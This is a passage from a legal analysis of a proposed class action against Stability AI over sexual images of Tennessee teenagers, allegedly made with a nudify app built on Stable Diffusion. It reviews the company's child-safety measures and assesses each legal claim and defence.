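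Some of the 13 reports probably concerned pictures that people uploaded, not ones a model made. Stability AI notes that one user could account for several reports, for example by repeatedly trying to upload images. It does not publish the number of requests it blocked. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) includes such a figure for a model-sharing site, which disclosed 252,511 prohibited prompts and 178 reports to NCMEC since April 2024. Without a similar figure from Stability AI, outsiders can't tell whether few people tried to misuse its service, its filters stopped them early, or the company missed some of them.

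None of the 13 can relate to the images that the acquaintance made in autumn 2025, because the reporting period ended before then. Stability AI promised to publish such a report every year from 2025. A second one, for the year to April 2026, would cover that autumn, but the company does not appear to have released it.

### Promises to child-safety groups

Thorn (2024) announced on April 23, 2024 that Stability AI and eight other companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had committed to a set of child-safety principles. Thorn had organised the effort with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. Stability AI had helped write the paper the principles are based on. Ella Irwin, then Stability AI's head of integrity, said the company would invest in "reasonable safeguards" against misuse.

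The full text, Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, contains some passages that the plaintiffs could use. In it, the company accepts that some models can combine adult sexual content with ordinary depictions of children to produce CSAM, and calls services that "nudify" pictures of children a severe violation of the children's rights. About 18 months before the acquaintance made at least some of his images, the company had therefore endorsed the central point of the plaintiffs' theory. The commitment came too late to show what the company understood when it released version 1.

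Stability AI promised to include information about an image's origin by default in everything its models produce. According to the transparency report, it attaches hidden data with the model's name and version to images made on its own servers. It has not done this for its open-weight models, and acknowledges that they need "further work".

If the Tennessee app sent its requests to Stability AI's servers, the files it got back should have been labeled with the model's name. A missing label would prove little, because the app's developer could have removed it or used downloaded weights, which don't add one.

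Stability AI also promised to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data. The transparency report does not mention this separation. A strict enough filter against sexual images would have much the same effect, but the company does not publish its filter's current setting.

Stability AI's promise most relevant to the plaintiffs' complaint is to use public sources to learn how people may be abusing its "platforms, products and models". This is one of the few ways a company could find out that a nudify app was running its weights on someone else's server. The transparency report describes how staff monitor the company's own service, but it doesn't describe any search of public sources for abuse elsewhere. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could ask whether anyone did such a search and what they found.

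Thorn has not checked Stability AI's progress. Portnoff and Simpson write that Thorn did not independently confirm, investigate or audit any company's information. Thorn let companies either answer a survey or link to reports they had already published, and Stability AI provided a link. Thorn offered an analysis of unfinished work only to companies that took the survey.

The analysis of other companies suggests what Thorn might have concluded about Stability AI. Portnoff told a film-effects company that its labelling standard, which Stability AI also uses, was vulnerable because people can strip the label from a file. By that measure, Stability AI's labelling would fall short even on its own servers. But its failure to label images from open-weight models is typical of the industry. Thorn found that adoption of labelling in open releases was "nearly zero", and argued that companies should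 give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including cleaned training data and documented tests for misuse.

The company's other partnerships provide tools and advice. It joined the IWF in July 2024, which gave it access to the charity's list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, according to IWF (2024). In 2025 it joined the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies working against online child abuse. It was one of 13 companies to join that year, bringing the membership to 60, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*.

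Before that, Stability AI took part in Pathways, the coalition's free programme for non-members. The company's transparency report gives the start date as July 2024, but its membership announcement gives 2025. Stability AI also presented membership as a sign of the "maturity" of its safety programme. The coalition has entry criteria, but it publishes most of its progress figures only for members as a group. For example, it reports that 25 of the 57 companies in its survey used red-teaming, but doesn't name the 25. Membership is therefore reasonable evidence that Stability AI takes part in this work, but weak evidence of how well any particular safeguard performs.

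### A copy downloaded in 2022

Suppose a developer downloaded version 1 in September 2022 and still runs it on a rented server. The table compares what Stability AI's current measures can do about that copy with what they can do elsewhere.

| Measure | Stability AI's own service | New open-weight models | The 2022 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and finished images | Yes | No, once someone downloads the weights | No |
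| Human review, account bans and reports to NCMEC | Yes | No, if someone else runs the model | No |
| Labels showing an image's origin | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Filters on training data | Yes, for models trained with them | Yes | No |
| Red-teaming and corrections before release | Yes, for models tested this way | Yes, though fine-tuning may undo corrections | No |
| Rules on acceptable use | Yes, and it can close accounts | On paper, with little means of detecting violations | At most on paper |

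Only the company's usage rules might apply to the old copy of version 1. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since July 31, 2025, bans CSAM, sexual images made without consent and other content showing sexual acts. It applies to anyone who uses the company's technology, explicitly including people who run the weights themselves under its research, community or enterprise licences. Version 1 came with an older licence, so the company might struggle to show that a developer who downloaded it in 2022 agreed to the new policy.

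Stability AI says it may suspend or end a violator's access to its products and services, but that penalty would also have little effect on this developer, who already has the model. The original licence, which Brooks described as prohibiting "a range of unlawful or misleading uses", still applies. To enforce it, the company would have to discover what the developer was doing and then probably go to court. It could have done that in 2022 too, so the newer measures add almost nothing for this copy.

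There may be a great many old copies of Stability AI's models. In a company description at the end of the IWF's 2024 announcement, the company claimed 178 million downloads of them from Hugging Face, but that figure includes language, audio and video models, and one person can download the same model many times. In the same description, it claimed, without giving a source or method, that Stable Diffusion "powers 80% of all AI-generated imagery globally". The plaintiffs could quote that claim if Stability AI argued that the Tennessee app was unlikely to have used its models, although the claim was more than a year old by autumn 2025.

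Other organisations can do a little more about old copies than the company can. Thorn wants search engines and model-sharing sites to remove nudify services and abusive models, which would make them harder to find. But a developer who already has a working app and customers could continue without search engines or model-sharing sites.

### Present care and past conduct

According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs also allege that Stability AI has declined to change its safeguards in response to the CSAM in version 1's training data. If they mean the company's safeguards in general, the allegation conflicts with the company's own documents. Since the Stanford audit in December 2023, Stability AI has reported checking training data against lists of known CSAM, having police test a model before release, and adopting a stricter usage policy. If the plaintiffs mean the copies of version 1 that people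 already had, the safeguards did not change, but Stability AI had no way to change them.

The company can reasonably present these measures as evidence that it now takes the problem seriously, because they require money and staff time, and some involve organisations with no obvious reason to favour it. On its safety page, Stability AI also argues that open release lets researchers and authorities "look under the hood" of a model. Outside researchers have tested and modified several versions of Stable Diffusion, which they could not have done as freely if the company had kept the models on its own servers.

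Part of the plaintiffs' answer is that the Thorn commitments and the partnerships all came after Stability AI had released versions 2.1 and XL, so they can't show that the company took enough care with those models or earlier ones. The plaintiffs could also argue that it should have acted sooner, particularly by checking its training data for known CSAM.

The measures would matter much more if the Tennessee app ran on Stable Diffusion 3 or 3.5. Stability AI released the downloadable weights of both in 2024, after the Thorn commitments, and says it tested all its models in that period. In that case, the plaintiffs would have to show that the tests or filters were inadequate, and could no longer rely mainly on the company's 2022 choices. Stability AI would have to explain how the model could be used this way when its tests had found no problems, perhaps by showing that the app's developer had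 modified the model.

The company's position would be different again if the developer had paid to use its servers. Checking uploads against known CSAM would not have stopped the acquaintance, because he allegedly started with ordinary photographs. Only the filter on prompts or the check on finished images could have stopped him, and both would have failed. But Stability AI might have unusually good records of what happened, since its service lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users to trace misuse.

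## Whether the legal claims reach the maker of an open-weight model

The plaintiffs' most promising claims against Stability AI are negligence and defective design, because both concern choices the company made before it released its models. The federal claims depend much more on who made and sent particular images and what the company knew about the people trading them. A company that gives its model away normally plays no part in making or sending the images and cannot see who trades them. There is no publicly known court ruling on any of these claims.

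### Where the case stands in December 2026

Five months after the amendment, neither company is publicly known to have answered the complaint or asked the court to dismiss it. There are no reports of a hearing or ruling, and the news coverage doesn't name the judge. On November 24, the newest item about the case on the news page of Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, was still *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026), a notice about a television segment from July 31.

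Some filings may have gone unreported. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving a complaint, or 90 days if it is abroad and agrees to skip formal service. Stability AI's response was probably due by October, unless the plaintiffs' lawyers had trouble serving the company in Britain or agreed to give it more time, as often happens in large cases.

The rulings that reporters have covered came in the separate Grok deepfake case (No. 5:26-cv-00772), which is before Judge P. Casey Pitts, according to KQED. In July he let the plaintiffs keep their pseudonyms (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On September 28 he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. xAI based its argument for Texas on terms that X's users had accepted, so Stability AI has no obvious way to use that argument.

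xAI's request to pause the civil case during related criminal proceedings is more relevant. Police had arrested the father of one of the plaintiffs in that case. The federal trafficking law, which the Tennessee teenagers also rely on, requires judges to pause civil suits brought under it while a criminal case about the same events is pending. Stability AI could ask for such a pause if the acquaintance's prosecution is unfinished. The teenagers might then do better to drop the trafficking claim, which is probably their weakest against the company.

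Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a third proposed class action that is also easy to confuse with this one. That suit alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive images that Grok itself has generated, which is separate from the allegation about Stability AI's training data.

### Which claims name Stability AI

Michigan Public says all five main kinds of claim, listed in the table below, are against "the companies". Lieff Cabraser likewise describes the claims without separating the two defendants. All five are therefore probably against Stability AI too, but neither account goes through the July complaint count by count.

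In March the lawyers headed all 13 counts "against all Defendants", when the only defendants were two xAI companies. If they kept that heading, Stability AI now faces some counts that hardly fit the company. One was about using the girls' likenesses to sell Grok subscriptions, and another was about failing to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC, a duty that arises only when a company knows about the material.

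| Claim | What the lawyers alleged about xAI in March | The difficulty with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Masha's Law | Its servers made, held and sent the images | Someone else's computer did all three |
| Trafficking law | It profited from customers who exploited minors | A free download creates no customer relationship |
| Defective design | Grok reached users without substantial change | The app's developer may have changed the model |
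| Negligence | It knew the risk and had received reports of misuse | It may have no duty to protect people from strangers' crimes |
| Public nuisance | It created and spread the images | It no longer controls the copies |

All of these difficulties would shrink if the app had used Stability AI's own servers.

### Masha's Law

To sue under Masha's Law, the plaintiffs must have suffered personal injury from one of the federal crimes it lists. In March, Lieff Cabraser relied on three of those crimes. One is knowingly producing an altered sexual image of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute it, or distributing such an image. The others are knowingly distributing CSAM and knowingly possessing it.

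The teenagers should have little trouble showing that altered photographs can count as child sexual abuse images. The March complaint cites *Doe v. Boland*, in which a lawyer had turned stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to use as court exhibits. In 2012, a federal appeals court upheld a $300,000 award against him, $150,000 for each girl. The award suggests that damages are counted per victim rather than per image, although Radio Big Boy (2026) describes the current demand as at least $150,000 per victim for each alleged violation.

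But Boland made the images himself. The lawyers similarly argued that Grok turned lawful photographs into illegal images on xAI's own servers.

If the Tennessee app ran on downloaded weights, the app's operator, not Stability AI, controlled the servers. Stability AI had already finished its part, perhaps long before. It released version 1 about three years before anyone took the homecoming photograph of Jane Doe 1 that the acquaintance allegedly altered.

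The plaintiffs could still argue that Stability AI "produced" the images through its model. In March they called the finished picture "the model's own creation", and a court could in theory treat a company as the producer of whatever its model creates. By that reasoning, though, a camera maker would produce every photograph taken with its cameras. The plaintiffs would answer that a camera doesn't supply the body in the picture. That is a fair distinction, but they would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly. The allegation that it knew of foreseeable misuse is not enough, because expecting somebody to commit a crime is different from knowingly committing it.

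The plaintiffs could also argue that the company helped the app's operator commit the crime. Courts have disagreed about whether victims can use Masha's Law against people who only assisted, and a June 2025 Supreme Court decision makes that argument harder in any case. Mexico had sued American gun makers for helping dealers who supplied traffickers, and had also complained about the guns' design. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that a company doesn't assist a crime merely by selling an ordinary product, knowing that some buyers will misuse it, and failing to prevent that. The plaintiffs could reply that Stability AI did more than fail to act, because it loosened a filter it already had.

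A more ambitious theory would be that the weights themselves contain CSAM from the training data, which would make every download an act of distribution. Copyright law offers some support for this. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick partly refused requests by Stability AI and three other companies to dismiss *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a suit by artists in the same federal district. He let the artists pursue their argument that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their work. But in November 2025, the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images that the weights do not store the pictures used in training.

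The theory would do nothing for the Tennessee teenagers even if it succeeded. Any images inside the weights would show other children.

The wording of Masha's Law could also divide the proposed class. The law protects people who were victims "while a minor", but the class includes anyone whose childhood photographs an app altered, even if it did so decades later. For people who were already adults when that happened, the lawyers could use a neighbouring provision they also cited in March. It lets any "person aggrieved" sue, but it doesn't provide the fixed $150,000, so each person would have to prove actual losses.

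### Benefiting from sex trafficking

The Trafficking Victims Protection Act lets victims sue the trafficker and anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. When the victim is under 18, the claim doesn't require proof of force or fraud, but it still requires a commercial sex act, meaning a sex act for which someone gives or receives something of value.

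In March the lawyers argued that making, possessing and distributing CSAM were commercial sex acts. The acquaintance allegedly traded Jane Doe 1's files for sexual images of other minors, which could count as the thing of value that a commercial sex act requires. But none of the three girls performed a sex act, and nobody recruited them for one. It is therefore hard to base a trafficking claim against either company on these images, which show acts that never happened.

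Stability AI's distance from the app gives it a further defence. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a trafficking claim to proceed against the software company Salesforce, which had supplied Backpage, an advertising site used for prostitution. The plaintiffs in that case alleged that Salesforce had a continuing business relationship with the site and had given it tailored advice on growing. A developer who downloads free weights has no comparable relationship with their maker. A benefit to Stability AI is also harder to show, because the plaintiffs would have to treat wider adoption of its model as something of value that came from this particular venture.

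How much Stability AI had to know may also depend on Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post but has an exception for trafficking. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, interpreted that exception narrowly in cases against Reddit in 2022 and the dating app Grindr in February 2025. It required evidence that the company itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and ignoring signs of abuse was not enough.

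If Section 230 doesn't apply to a downloadable model, the plaintiffs could use the easier "should have known" standard, but they would still need to identify a venture that Stability AI had joined. Their case would be considerably stronger if the developer had paid for a commercial licence.

### Defective design

Under California law, a product can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The second test suits this case better, since few consumers have clear expectations about model weights. It also favours plaintiffs, because once they show that the design caused their injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

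The court would first have to accept that the weights are a product. In a 1991 case about a mushroom guide whose readers had fallen seriously ill, the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software might be. In the federal litigation over social media and young people, a judge in the same California district assessed the platforms feature by feature in 2023 and allowed some of the design claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot continue so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed.

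The choice of training images fits that approach fairly well because it determines what the model can do. Tennessee law could be less helpful to the plaintiffs. The July complaint includes a Tennessee subclass, which suggests that their lawyers may want to rely on that state's law, but Tennessee's product liability statute defines a product as a "tangible object or goods", which describes a downloaded file poorly.

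Who supplied the product also matters. California can hold every business in the chain of distribution strictly liable, including one that gives a product away to promote itself. Stability AI helped release version 1, so it would have difficulty arguing that it was outside that chain unless the app used Runway's version 1.5. In August, according to Radio Big Boy, the company again said it had had safeguards since "taking over development" of the models in late 2022. That statement ties it more closely to versions 2.0 and 2.1.

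In March the lawyers alleged that Grok had reached the public without substantial change and that offenders had used it as intended. They may be unable to make either allegation about Stability AI's model. After its release, the app's developer could have fine-tuned the model, removed its safety classifier or combined it with other software.

A later change to a product normally excuses its maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen the change. Stability AI encouraged developers to modify its models, and Mostaque told users who disliked version 2.0's filter that they could fine-tune around it. The rule for component makers would help the company more. Someone who supplies a sound component is generally not responsible for a dangerous product that another business builds with it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in designing that product. The plaintiffs would answer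 that the component was never sound, since it could already generate sexual images when the company released it.

#### Whether a safer design was available

The plaintiffs can point to a safer product that Stability AI built and released, version 2.0, whereas plaintiffs in design cases often have to rely on an expert's outline of one. If the app used version 2.1 or a later model, the company already knew how to apply a stricter filter when it chose a looser one.

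The argument is nearly as strong for version 1. LAION had published scores for sexual content with its list of images, so the developers could have filtered out high-scoring images in 2022 without developing a new method. Version 2.0's filter came only three months after version 1.

Stability AI's best reply is that the strict filter made the product worse, and a court weighing risks against benefits would have to consider that. But the company would need evidence from its own tests that no intermediate setting gave acceptable results.

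The plaintiffs must also show that the safer design would have prevented their injuries or made them less likely. This may be harder to prove, because the app's developer would have had a commercial reason to undo a stricter filter by fine-tuning.

Keeping the weights on Stability AI's servers would have been a much more effective precaution than any filter. But a court might regard a hosted service as a different product rather than a safer version of the same one, and would probably hesitate to declare every open-weight release defective. The plaintiffs may not need such a ruling. CyberScoop quotes a passage from the July complaint about "model-level safeguards", which suggests that they are challenging how Stability AI built the models rather than open release itself.

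### Negligence and the people in between

The plaintiffs can prove negligence without showing that weights are a product, but they need to show that Stability AI owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and thereby caused their harm. They also have to explain why the company should be liable for crimes committed by people it had never met.

California law usually doesn't require people to protect a stranger from a third person, but it does require them not to create unreasonable risks themselves. The line between the two can be hard to draw. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles after a disc jockey. The teenagers forced another driver off the road, killing him. Their recklessness didn't excuse the station, because the contest had encouraged it.

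A 2018 case against Apple is closer to this one and had the opposite outcome. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, had hit another car and killed a child. The family argued that Apple had designed a way to disable the app while a user was driving but chose not to include it. A California appeals court found that Apple owed the family no duty and that the crash was too remote from its design decision.

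Stability AI would surely cite that case, since the plaintiffs also accuse the company of leaving out a precaution it knew how to build. The plaintiffs can distinguish the case to some extent. FaceTime distracted a driver but did not perform the dangerous act, whereas an image model produces the harmful picture itself. Stability AI had also released the safer version before it loosened the filter.

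At least two people, the app's developer and the acquaintance, probably stood between Stability AI and the girls. There may have been more, since one person can modify a model, another can build an app with it and a third can sell the app. Their crimes wouldn't automatically free the company from responsibility. A crime doesn't normally break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless.

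The developer's conduct is probably the easiest for the plaintiffs to explain, because modification was a normal and expected use of the model. Mostaque's remarks from November 2022 and the child-safety principles that Stability AI endorsed in April 2024 would help show that the company could foresee a nudify app, but both came after the release of version 1.

Whoever sold the app made a more independent choice, to build a business on undressing people in photographs. In the *Second Amended Complaint* against several nudify operators, San Francisco's city attorney accuses them of "exploiting open-source AI image generation models". Stability AI could use that phrase to present itself as another party whose work the operators abused, while the plaintiffs could use it to show that these businesses rely on open models. The phrase doesn't name the models the operators used.

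The acquaintance is the most obviously guilty person in the chain, and both companies will probably emphasise this. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, reported that xAI had already gone further and sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok, while other people were suing xAI on the theory that the company was responsible. Both theories can hold, because the law can make an offender and a careless company liable for the same injury. In California, a defendant found merely negligent pays only its own share of damages for emotional distress, so even if the teenagers win, they could receive a fairly small sum from Stability AI.

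Another objection is that stricter safeguards might not have prevented the harm, because the developer could have used a rival model or an older version instead. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and it generally isn't if the same harm would have happened anyway. The best evidence would be the developer's own records. If they show that the developer chose Stable Diffusion because it was easier to adapt or gave more convincing results, the objection is much weaker.

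Statutes on nudify tools could give the plaintiffs another way to prove negligence, since violating a safety law can be evidence of it. In 2025, Tennessee made it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess technology specifically designed to create AI-made CSAM. That law might cover some apps or fine-tuned models, but a general image generator isn't specifically designed to create CSAM.

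Minnesota's ban on AI nudification looks less useful here because the three girls live in Tennessee and the ban took effect on August 1, 2026, months after police arrested the acquaintance. A federal court has twice refused to block the law while xAI challenges it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law remains in force for now, but the court has not finally decided whether it is valid. It could matter to later victims in Minnesota if it covers the makers of models as well as the services that run them.

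### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health or safety. In March the lawyers argued that Grok's images normalise child abuse, draw some people into offending and teach teenagers to exploit one another. They also argued that the girls had suffered an injury particular to them, which private individuals normally need to sue over a public nuisance.

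The claim appeals to plaintiffs because it addresses a technology's total effect and can support an order to reduce the harm. But courts have been wary of applying it to manufacturers. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the drugs after selling them. Stability AI has even less control over a model it has released, because anyone can copy the file.

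California courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims. In 2017 an appeals court there held former makers of lead paint responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted it for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That precedent fits xAI better than Stability AI, since the plaintiffs accuse xAI of advertising "spicy" content. Stability AI did advertise "less restrictive" filtering in version 2.1, but its licence prohibited unlawful use, and the public accounts of the July complaint don't mention it promoting its models for undressing people. Without such promotion, the nuisance claim against Stability AI is probably weaker than the negligence claim.

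### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects providers of online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. It is a poor fit for a downloaded model, because Stability AI supplies weights that are its own work and doesn't run the service that makes the picture.

The company could argue that the acquaintance was the author of the images, consistent with its comparison of AI to a paintbrush. The plaintiffs would reply that he supplied an ordinary photograph and the model added all the sexual content. Section 230 does not protect a service from liability for content it helped create, so the plaintiffs' view of how diffusion models work would help them here as well as under Masha's Law.

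Recent rulings also leave room for design claims. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because they objected to Snap's own design and not to anybody's message. In August 2025 it ruled that Section 230 blocked most claims by two boys whose abuse images had circulated on Twitter. It allowed two claims, both about the company's own conduct, over its delay in reporting the images to NCMEC and the design of its tools for reporting abuse. In February 2026 the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (U.S. Supreme Court, *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc*, 2026).

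The images have little chance of constitutional protection. The March complaint cites three federal appeals courts that refused to protect sexual images made by altering pictures of real children. The Ninth Circuit has been more cautious, deciding in 2013 only that no clear Supreme Court precedent protected such images. The Anderegg ruling is a poor guide because the children in Anderegg's pictures were not real.

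Stability AI would have a better free-speech argument about the model than about the images. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some circumstances, and the company could argue that publishing weights helps researchers exchange ideas. That argument is weakened because people mostly use weights to make pictures, and hardly anyone can read them. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case declined, at that early stage, to treat even a chatbot's words as protected speech.

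The argument becomes more serious if the plaintiffs win and ask for a broad order. Lawful sexual images of adults are protected speech, and in March the lawyers argued that a model able to sexualise adults can't be stopped from making CSAM. An order based on that reasoning would prevent people from making a lot of lawful material. A judge would probably prefer a narrower one, such as a requirement to check training data and test future models.

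### Suing a British company in California

Stability AI could question the case's connection to California, since its parent company is British and the three girls live in Tennessee.

Stability AI has defended other cases in the same federal district. Stability AI (2023) asked the court there to dismiss the artists' copyright suit, in a motion for both its British company and an American one, Stability AI, Inc. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of Getty's claims against the British company proceed in that district. Getty had first sued in Delaware, where the company objected that the court had no power over it.

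A company that defends one lawsuit in a court doesn't thereby consent to that court's jurisdiction over every later one. For the state-law claims, the plaintiffs will want to show that relevant work on the models, or on their release, happened in California. The federal claims give them a broader basis for jurisdiction, because a federal court can consider a foreign company's dealings with the United States as a whole if no single state has jurisdiction over it. The court may then also hear state-law claims about the same events.

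In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit also made it easier to sue online businesses based elsewhere, when it ruled that a Californian could sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over data it had taken from his phone. The ruling helps the Tennessee teenagers less directly, because they were injured outside California. But an objection to jurisdiction would be more likely to delay their claims than end them, because they could try again in Tennessee if Stability AI won on that point.
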